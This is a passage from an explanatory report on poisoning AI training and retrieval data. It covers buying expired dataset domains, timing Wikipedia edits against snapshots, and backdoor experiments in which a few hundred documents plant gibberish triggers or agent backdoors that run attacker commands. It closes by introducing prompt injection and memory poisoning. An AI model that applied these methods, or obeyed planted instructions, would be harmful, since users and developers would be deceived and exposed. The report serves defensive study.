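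"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports tests of this attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. The first test replaced 1,000 captioned pictures, 0.00025% of the total, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. A model trained on this copy gave the target picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter treat a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

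Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had already used this method. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in CC-3M, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found none, although about 183 million of its 408 million pictures had changed by August 2022. They checked only a few thousand of the domains with changed pictures by hand, so they could have missed a small attack. Their search also covered just two datasets and ended in 2022.

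### Catching Wikipedia at a predictable moment

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes. Developers are supposed to download official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead of crawling the live site. If a false edit is live when the snapshot program copies the page, the edit stays in the snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues named this frontrunning poisoning because the attacker makes the edit just before the page is copied.

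At the time of the study, the English Wikipedia made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their identification numbers, at almost the same speed each time, and took nearly a day. An attacker could therefore estimate when the program would reach a given article:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of last snapshot)

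If the last snapshot began at midnight and copied an article at 09:20, and the next one begins at 02:00, the program should reach the article at about 11:20. Wikipedia publishes when each snapshot started but not when it copied each article, so the researchers worked out the copying times from which edits the previous snapshot included. Allowing for error in both steps, they could predict when an article would next be copied to within about an hour on average.

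About 32% of the reversals the researchers studied took longer than an hour. But an attacker has to edit early enough to make the snapshot, which gives volunteers more time to react. Using the timing estimates least favourable to the attacker, the researchers calculated that false edits could get into 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English, mainly because smaller encyclopedias can be copied faster and more predictably. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

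The 6.5% figure is better understood as the chance that a single attempt to poison one Wikipedia article succeeds. An attacker who cares about a few obscure articles can try again at the next snapshot, but nobody could realistically poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because moderators would block the accounts long before that. The researchers inferred everything from the public edit history and made no edits.

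### What the dataset keepers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten original datasets. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, now include a short code for each picture that no longer matches if the file changes. The researchers also added a check of these codes to the most popular download program, but users have to turn it on. Three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the warning, had no such codes.

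One reason for reluctance to check pictures against the original files may be that the check also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Requiring exact matches would therefore discard 62% of the available pictures to prevent an attack that nobody had yet seen. Staff at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release while trusted moderators correct it, but they did not report that Wikipedia had adopted either.

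### Shared datasets and models

Developers also download finished datasets and models from public repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone with a free account can upload files. An attacker who uploads a model controls every weight in it and only needs people to trust the name on it. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated model poisoning, which alters a model directly rather than through its training data. It edited an open language model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The edit barely affected the model's score on a standard test.

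Some uploads attack the user's computer instead. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face with hidden code that could run when somebody loaded the file. A developer who loads one on a machine that also stores training data may give the attacker access to that data.

A compromised file can also spread from one dataset to others drawn from it. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest image datasets in full and more often use smaller subsets. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en. If an attacker controls a picture in the larger dataset and that picture is included in the subset, people who train on the subset will train on the picture too, even if they have never heard of the larger dataset.

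### Hired labellers and contractors

Post-training requires examples and judgements that the web does not supply, so developers pay people to write them. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists for this work. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that it has nearly five million registered experts. An outsider who wants to become one of them has to pass Mercor's screening, which is harder than registering a website.

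A malicious contractor can do more than most web attackers, because someone who writes both a question and its model answer controls the content and the label. Developers can limit this risk by having several people label the same item. If 1% of workers are corrupt and cooperate, and three workers chosen at random vote on each label, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.03%, compared with 1% if one person decides. Voting is less useful for long written answers, which usually have one author. A reviewer can check them, but a skilled author can make a false answer look as good as a true one.

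### User feedback

Many AI services let people rate answers, and some developers train on those ratings or on the conversations. An attacker needs only an account, can often open hundreds, and can concentrate false ratings on one target. Suppose a service collects a million ratings a month and an attacker adds 500. That is 0.05% of the total, but if all 500 go to a rarely asked question that has 200 honest ratings, they make up 71% of the ratings for that question.

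Email services faced this problem years before chatbots did. Elie Bursztein, who led research on abuse at Google, wrote in 2018 that groups of spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. The attackers used a button available to every user, and their attempts are among the clearest documented cases of criminals trying to poison a deployed system.

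### Break-ins and the theft from Mercor

An intruder who gets into a company's data storage may be able to read the data, change it or both. Most known cases involve theft. The theft at Mercor in March 2026 is unusually well documented because the company investigated it with outside specialists and published its findings.

The data breach at Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that a group called TeamPCP had hidden malicious code in the library that collected passwords and access keys. The code was discovered and removed within hours, but by then Mercor had installed it. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The access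 may have lasted for days because removing malicious code does not cancel the keys it has already stolen.

Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, said that it had taken about four terabytes. The public evidence about what these contained varies in strength.

| What | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of Mercor's experts | Mercor confirms it |
| Customers' information | Mercor admits a "very limited" impact and gives no details |
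| Workplace messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to an AI system | Lapsus$ published samples that appear genuine |
| 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database | Lapsus$ claims it |
| Contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers | Contractors allege it in lawsuits |
| Labelled training data, selection rules and labelling instructions | Journalists report it as possible |

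Mercor (2026) attributes the small effect on its customers to many of them having contractors work on the customers' own platforms instead of Mercor's. The sizes in the table are from a TechCrunch report that SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) relayed. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports at least seven lawsuits by April. Mercor has called the allegations speculative.

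The last row of the table matters most for poisoning. The Next Web (2026), citing Wired, reported that the theft may have exposed how several AI companies select data, instruct labellers and plan training. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. It later ended the relationship, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor, however, wrote in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. The two claims conflict unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

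Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it is unclear how much labelled data was stolen, but that competitors would have reason to want it. The thieves reportedly asked $1 million for a copy, less than the $1.5 million-plus that Mercor pays its contractors each day to produce such data. A buyer would have no way to tell whether the thieves had altered it.

### Records that models repeat

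A thief can sometimes get training data out of the model itself. General patterns in language help a model predict most sentences, but they don't predict a particular phone number, so the model can predict the number well only by storing it in its weights. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, because each repetition moves the weights in the same direction.

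A model is far more likely to reproduce a long passage if it has memorised the text than if it has only learned the general pattern. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.5 will produce all 50 correctly about once in a quadrillion attempts, but at 0.99 per token it will do so 61% of the time. An attacker can therefore generate a lot of text and look for passages to which the model gives unusually high probability, which suggests it memorised them.

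In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers recovered 604 memorised passages of training data from GPT-2 by querying the model. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. In 2023, a team that included Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. The model eventually stopped and began to output other text, some of it copied from its training data. The team collected more than 10,000 memorised passages with $200 of queries. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some human solutions from a programming test, which shows that newer models memorise too.

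An attacker who extracts training data from a model gets scattered pieces instead of the whole dataset, and usually can't choose which ones. A break-in yields more data, but extraction requires only permission to use the model.

### How theft helps with tampering

An attacker who has stolen the training data can train a surrogate model on the same examples as the real model, not just similar ones, and test poisoned data on it in private.

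Stolen selection rules also help attackers get poisoned records past the developer's filter. Suppose an attacker needs 100 poisoned records in the training set and the filter rejects nine out of ten. The attacker would normally have to submit about 1,000 records, and the 900 rejected ones may alert the developer. Stolen rules let the attacker test the records privately and submit only the 100 that pass. Stolen labelling instructions could help a corrupt contractor write false answers that satisfy reviewers, and a list of contractors gives an attacker people to bribe or impersonate.

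Passwords and keys that people leave in the data give outsiders the most direct help. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders took billing records, access keys, datasets and other AI-related data. In the second break-in, they also ran their own program on the company's development machines, which requires more control than copying files.

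One affected customer was Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises Cursor's explanation. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to an online folder containing records of its coding agents' actions. Some of the records contained other, unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered version of an add-on in the store from which Cursor's users install software. The attack altered a program, but the same steps would work against training data if the credentials in the folder allowed someone to change it.

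In its published findings, Mercor does not mention altered data or say whether the intruder could have changed any. A customer could be sure the files it received were unaltered only by comparing them with copies from before 24 March that someone had kept out of the intruder's reach.

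## How much poisoned data a language model needs

An outsider who can get text into a language model's training data still has to get enough of it in to change the model. The argument that poisoning large models is practical rests on four claims:

1. Outsiders can get harmful text into the training corpus.
2. A small amount of it is enough.
3. The effect survives the developer's filters and all later training.
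4. The resulting behaviour does real damage.

Expired domains, well-timed edits and open comment forms make the claim about access plausible. The other three claims are harder to establish because they must all hold for the same attack. An attack that needs very few documents is no threat if filters remove them all. Even if an attack survives every stage of training, it matters little if it only has a minor effect, such as making the model prefer one brand of printer.

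Researchers test these claims by training models from scratch on data they have poisoned. This is expensive, so the models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### 250 documents

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to trace the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and in the main experiments they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the results could not show whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data or a fixed number of documents.

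Poisoning 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would require 10 billion poisoned tokens, which few attackers could place. If 100 million tokens are enough regardless of corpus size, an attacker needs to poison only 0.001% of that corpus.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the standard amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran every combination three times.

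Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger and random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, which indicated that the text was noticeably degraded.

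With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor worked equally well even though this percentage fell by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% to 5% of the examples. The backdoor's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

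The number of poisoned examples needed varies between attacks and between training runs. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, 80% success took between 20 and 90 poisoned examples, depending on the step size. In pretraining, the researchers tried only three numbers, and 250 was the smallest that worked, so the real threshold for making a model produce gibberish lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

### Why the number can matter more than the percentage

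The simple fraud classifier described earlier shows how this is possible. An example changes a feature's weight only if it contains that feature, so clean examples, which lack the trigger, do not change the trigger's weight. A few hundred poisoned examples will move that weight about as far among 10 million clean examples as among 10,000.

Adding clean records weakens an attack that shifts an average, because the poisoned records become a smaller share of the data. It does not protect against an attack that uses a feature missing from the clean data.

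A large network has no weights reserved for the trigger, so training on clean data can partly disrupt a backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for this because they need fewer examples to learn.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides another rough check. The researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short texts praising one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the praised company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so slightly more than half the time.

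Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a percentage. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so readers can convert the percentages into token counts.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Share of training data | Shift towards the chosen company before post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
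| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 points |

Similar numbers of poisoned tokens produced similar shifts, although the percentage of tokens that were poisoned differed by a factor of ten. The comparison is rough because the larger model had twice as many poisoned tokens in each pair and the effect seems to level off at about 20 points. But it suggests the same conclusion as the gibberish experiment, even though this attack used no trigger.

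The results of Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack are also consistent with those of Souly and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' attack clearly worked when at least 0.001% of the training data (1 million tokens) was poisoned, but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents (about 170,000 tokens) and worked with 250 (about 420,000 tokens).

### From gibberish to harmful actions

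Writing gibberish is easy to learn, because any random output will do. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more specific backdoor, which would make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data to act as an agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer.

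The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was ordinary text that already appears in the target's requests, so the attacker would need no access once the agent was in use.

| After all post-training | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters, at least one success in 32 attempts | 92.7% | 10.5% |
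| Range across three training runs | 87.9–96.7% | 3.8–20.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, success per single attempt | 50.9% | 1.8% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, at least one success in 32 attempts | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, at least one success in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 2.1% |

Hu and colleagues argue for measuring success across 32 attempts because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent with many users, but for a single request the relevant figures are those per attempt.

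The gap between the two measures also shows that the rare-string backdoor worked unevenly across requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of success per attempt, about 44% would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of requests.

For both triggers, the attack succeeded more often in larger models. Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so the increase is an effect of size. However, results varied a lot between runs. With the ordinary-text trigger, success rates for the three models of 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

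The dose was also far larger than in the gibberish experiment. At 0.1%, the poison amounted to 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents, roughly 240 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, with one training run for each. The table gives their results for the rare-string trigger.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Model size and training data | At least one success in 32 attempts |
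| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 50,000 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% |
| 250 | 50,000 | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | 0.8% |

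The researchers emphasise that the backdoor survived even at 0.0005% of the data, in the run with 2,500 documents and 4 billion parameters. But it barely survived, succeeding in only 0.07% of single attempts, or about one in 1,400.

This run is the fairest comparison with the gibberish backdoor, because its documents were shorter and its 500,000 poisoned tokens are close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. The gibberish backdoor worked reliably, but the one in this run almost never did. Post-training, which only the agents went through, may explain part of the difference. Three further runs with 250 documents and the ordinary-text trigger produced no successes. The finding that 250 documents are enough for a gibberish backdoor therefore does not extend to harmful actions.

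A fixed but much larger number of poisoned documents might still be enough for harmful actions. The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents covered three sizes of model and corpus. Their success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, which fits neither a fixed number nor a fixed percentage. Each size was run only once, and results varied widely between runs elsewhere in the study, so these figures can't show whether a fixed number is enough.

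The wording of the poison mattered at least as much as the amount. Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents in two styles. At the same 0.1% dose, with the same trigger and model size, one style gave 92.7% and the other 3.2%. Any estimate of how many documents an attack needs therefore depends on the best documents written so far, and a later attacker may write better ones.

It is unclear whether an outsider could place 100 million tokens in a training corpus. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a corpus, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for an open model called OLMo and an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Multiplying the two gives almost 0.3%. But the 6.5% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could realistically alter. Wikipedia's share of the training data has also shrunk. According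 to Graf and colleagues, it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent corpus for the same family of models.

### Getting through the filters

In all the training experiments above, the researchers either added the poison after the developers' usual filters had run or did not run those filters at all. Graf and colleagues examined the filters separately. They considered an attacker who automatically posts comments on other people's websites, and estimated how many of those comments would end up in a training corpus. Rather than posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in pages from the Common Crawl archive, then ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3.

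The estimate multiplies three shares:

share of pages that accept comments × share of comments that survive text extraction × share of those pages that pass the filters

= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The last factor is the product of three pass rates. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the poisoned pages, language checks let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of what remained, so about 5.5% passed all three. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which suggests that the filters mainly rejected pages for poor quality and that the poison had little effect.

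An attacker who picked pages blindly would need to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, although they note that many sites may block bots in ways that a saved page does not show.

The 250-document threshold fits this attack badly, though. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. To place the same 420,000 tokens, the attacker would need 8,400 comments to survive and so would have to post about 210,000 comments. Someone with a network of bots could still do this, but the campaign would be much more visible.

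Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Zhang and colleagues had expected a similar result from ordinary filters. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text may catch random characters but may miss a fluent English paragraph that says one printer is better than another.

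The evidence that a very small amount of poisoned data is enough is therefore strongest for gibberish, which is also the easiest poison to remove. False claims get past filters more often. Hu and colleagues did not test filters on their documents, but at least some of the documents read like ordinary technical writing, so filters that look for strange text would probably miss those.

### Surviving later training

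After a model is trained on poisoned web text, its developer puts it through post-training, usually with carefully checked data. Zhang and colleagues tested whether four kinds of poisoning survived post-training when 0.1% of the initial training data was poisoned.

| Intended behaviour | Needs a trigger | Measurable after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
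| Repeat the user's or developer's private instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Favour one product, or state a particular falsehood | No | Yes |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No |

After post-training, one poisoned model with 7 billion parameters answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California. But safety training removed the backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. The trigger still changed their answers, often making them incoherent, but a safety classifier found no consistent increase in unsafe answers. The researchers say their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern, so a more capable model might keep the backdoor.

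Souly and colleagues also found that the backdoor in their German-switching model slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text alone. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule. They then trained the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples were enough to weaken the backdoor considerably.

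This test favoured the developer because the new training directly opposed the planted behaviour. Safety training opposes harmful answers in the same way, which may explain why it removed that backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' study. But developers do not train a model specifically to avoid writing gibberish after a string they don't know about.

The backdoor created by Hu and colleagues survived three stages of clean post-training. In the largest model, the ordinary-text trigger worked 92.0% of the time after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Immediately after pretraining, it had worked only 30.2% of the time, and the rare-string trigger 0.4%. The model could not yet follow the conversation format used in the tests, so the tests understated the backdoor until post-training taught the model that format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could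 therefore have missed the backdoor.

Findings differ on whether poisoning lasts longer in larger models. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted shrank more in larger models. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points after fine-tuning, while the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern with size, except that larger models leaked more of their private instructions. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors lasted longer in larger models, but Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data.

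The results may disagree because Hu and colleagues used a trigger and Graf and colleagues did not. Clean post-training data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it may do little to weaken the backdoor. A preference for Citroën appears in answers to ordinary questions like those used in post-training, so post-training may weaken it more. Graf and colleagues also used less varied poison, repeating 40 short texts for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues used up to half a million different documents. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the trend in either study could reverse at larger sizes.

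### Whether the behaviour matters

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish has practical uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could put the trigger on its own web pages, so that any chatbot that looked them up would output gibberish. A competitor could do the same to make a product look broken. The harm is limited because the failure is obvious to the user.

False beliefs are harder to notice and need no trigger, so they affect everyone who asks about the subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false medical claims. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, this took 2,000 articles about vaccines, which a language model wrote for about $5. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content than a clean model but scored as well on the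 usual medical tests, so a hospital comparing models by those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

That study used a dose of 1 million tokens, the smallest at which Zhang and colleagues found clear gibberish after post-training. Its effect was much weaker, but the two results are hard to compare because the false articles have to outweigh the good deal that a clean model has already learned about vaccines from other text, while a clean model has learned nothing about the trigger.

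Measurements of brand preference need similar care because both Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to two prepared sentences. A model that gives "Citroën is more reliable" a slightly higher probability than the reverse may still tell a user that both makes are fine. After fine-tuning, the shift in the largest model Graf and colleagues tested was between 2 and 4 points at every dose. Few users would notice this in a single conversation, but it might still be worth something to a company over millions of conversations.

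The agent backdoor would do the most damage, because an attacker who can run a program on someone's computer can steal or destroy whatever the agent has access to. The attacker could also replace the program at any time without changing the model again. Ordinary use would give little warning, since the finished agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts on requests without the trigger, and their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models.

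Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent wrote the harmful command. Another language model classified 94% to 99% of the commands as ones that would have worked if run. In real use, the damage would also depend on whether the software around the agent ran such a command without human approval.

### General loss of quality

Poisoned data can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the share of poisoned tokens, which they call *ε*. They trained poisoned and clean models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters in the same way and compared their perplexity on clean text:

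loss of quality = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage falls as the poison gets rarer. Reducing the poison from 1% of the data to 0.1% cuts the damage by a factor of 100 if *a* is 2, but by a factor of only 10 if *a* is 1.

Standard theory predicts that *a* is 2. A model with a single weight *w* shows why. Suppose that its error on clean data is lowest at *w*₀ and rises on either side like a bowl:

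error on clean data = ½ × *h* × (*w* − *w*₀)²

Here *h* is the steepness of the bowl. The poisoned data pulls the weight sideways with a force *g*. When the poison is a small share *ε* of the data, training settles at a point about *ε* × *g*/*h* away from *w*₀. Putting that distance into the formula gives

extra error on clean data ≈ ½ × *h* × (*ε* × *g*/*h*)² = *ε*² × *g*²/(2*h*)

A model's error barely changes near its minimum, so a small shift in the weights does very little harm, and doubling the amount of poison quadruples the harm. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for models with any number of weights, provided that the error changes smoothly, it curves upwards in every direction from its minimum, and the clean model used for comparison is exactly at that minimum.

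The exponents the researchers measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length, so at least one of the conditions must fail in practice. They discuss two ways this could happen.

Training normally stops before the model reaches the bottom of the bowl. On a slope, a small push changes the height in proportion to the size of the push, so *a* equals 1. This effect should be strongest early in training.

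The bowl is also nearly flat in many directions. In those directions *h* is tiny, so even a little poison can eventually move the weights a long way, but training moves them slowly. Longer training improves what the model learns from rare clean examples and also gives the poison more time to act. If the remaining clean error shrinks with training time *T* as *T*^−*β* and the influence of the poison grows as *T*^*γ*, then at the point where the two balance

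*a* = 2*β*/(*β* + *γ*)

With *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5, for instance, *a* is about 1.33. The researchers measured the curvature of one model with 168 million parameters and found the large number of nearly flat directions that this explanation requires. They acknowledge that the link between their equations and real training rests on assumptions they have not proved.

They also built a simplified model that can be solved exactly, in which each example carries information about only one weight. When there are few examples per weight, the poisoned examples affect a small share of the weights but badly distort each one. When there are many, every weight receives a little poison and enough clean data to outweigh it. In one version of the model, *a* is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so making the poison 100 times rarer would reduce the damage by a factor of 10 or 100, compared with 10,000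 under the standard theory. Small amounts of poison may therefore do more general harm than the standard theory suggests, especially when clean data is scarce.

General damage still depends on the poisoned share of the data, while a simple backdoor seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were a share more than 20 times smaller in the largest model's training data than in the smallest's. General damage to the largest model would be more than 400 times smaller under the square law, or more than 20 times smaller if damage is proportional to the share, yet the backdoor was just as strong. As training sets grow, a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes harder to notice from a model's overall quality, but the backdoor stays just as effective.

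### What remains untested on frontier models

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that went through both poisoned pretraining and full post-training had 7 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which they describe as orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable to their attack. That prediction extrapolates from a trend across three model sizes, and Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend, which is a reason for caution.

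Another gap in the evidence is the effect of longer training. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 5% of the data used for the full OLMo model. Souly and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter for most models and at most 40. In a much longer run, the additional clean data could weaken a backdoor, although poison scattered through the corpus would also keep reinforcing it.

Commercial developers also do more post-training than Hu and colleagues, whose last stage used 200 practice tasks. Many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, which Hu and colleagues left out. Nobody has published a test of whether the effects of poisoned data survive that stage.

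The planted behaviours were also simple, and even the harmful one only required the model to reproduce a fixed command. A coding agent that inserted a different, well-hidden flaw into each program it worked on would be more dangerous, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could produce one. None of the experiments followed a single attack from a public web page through a developer's filters, pretraining and post-training to a finished product.

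Zhang and colleagues propose that developers find out for themselves by planting harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large training runs. This would add little cost because they are training the models anyway. To test the filters as well, developers would have to add the planted documents to the raw web data before filtering.

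## Misleading information that systems read while in use

Many AI systems search for information while in use and base their answers on whatever text the search returns. An attacker can therefore make a chatbot give a false answer without tampering with its training data. The attack does not change the model's weights, so the attacker does not have to wait for a new training run, and a false page can change an answer within a day.

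### How a system looks things up

Suppose a benefits office has an assistant that answers staff questions from a collection of documents. Retrieval, the fetching of documents while a system is in use, takes four steps:

1. A member of staff types a question, such as how soon a claimant must report a move.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns the question into a list of numbers, its embedding. It has already done this for every text in the collection, and texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.
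3. The software scores each text by how closely its embedding matches the question's, and keeps the best few.
4. The software puts those texts into the model's input together with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

A common way to calculate the score is to multiply the numbers in the same position in the two embeddings and add up the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The question's embedding is (0.9, 0.4).

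| Text | Embedding | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official guidance on every change of circumstances | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82 |
| Forum post about reporting a move, with the wrong deadline | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.81 + 0.12 = 0.93 |
| Guide to the office car park | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17 |

The forum post scores highest because it covers only this question, while the official guidance covers many others. The score measures whether a text is about the right subject, not whether it is true. The guidance would probably score higher for most other questions, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who cares only about this deadline. A false claim in training data, by contrast, has to outweigh everything else the model has learned about the subject.

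Chatbots that search the web add a search engine, whose results also depend on factors such as a site's reputation. Some assistants have a third source, a memory of notes saved from earlier conversations, which the software searches in much the same way.

### False content, planted instructions and false memories

Misleading text can do harm in three ways. It can contain false content, such as a wrong deadline, which the model repeats as fact. It can also contain instructions to the model, such as to recommend a certain product, and these may be invisible to human readers. This is called prompt injection, and it can work because the model receives the user's request and the fetched text as one stream of tokens. The text can also lead an assistant to save a false entry in its memory, which is called memory poisoning.

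| Attack | What the attacker needs | How long it lasts | What removes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
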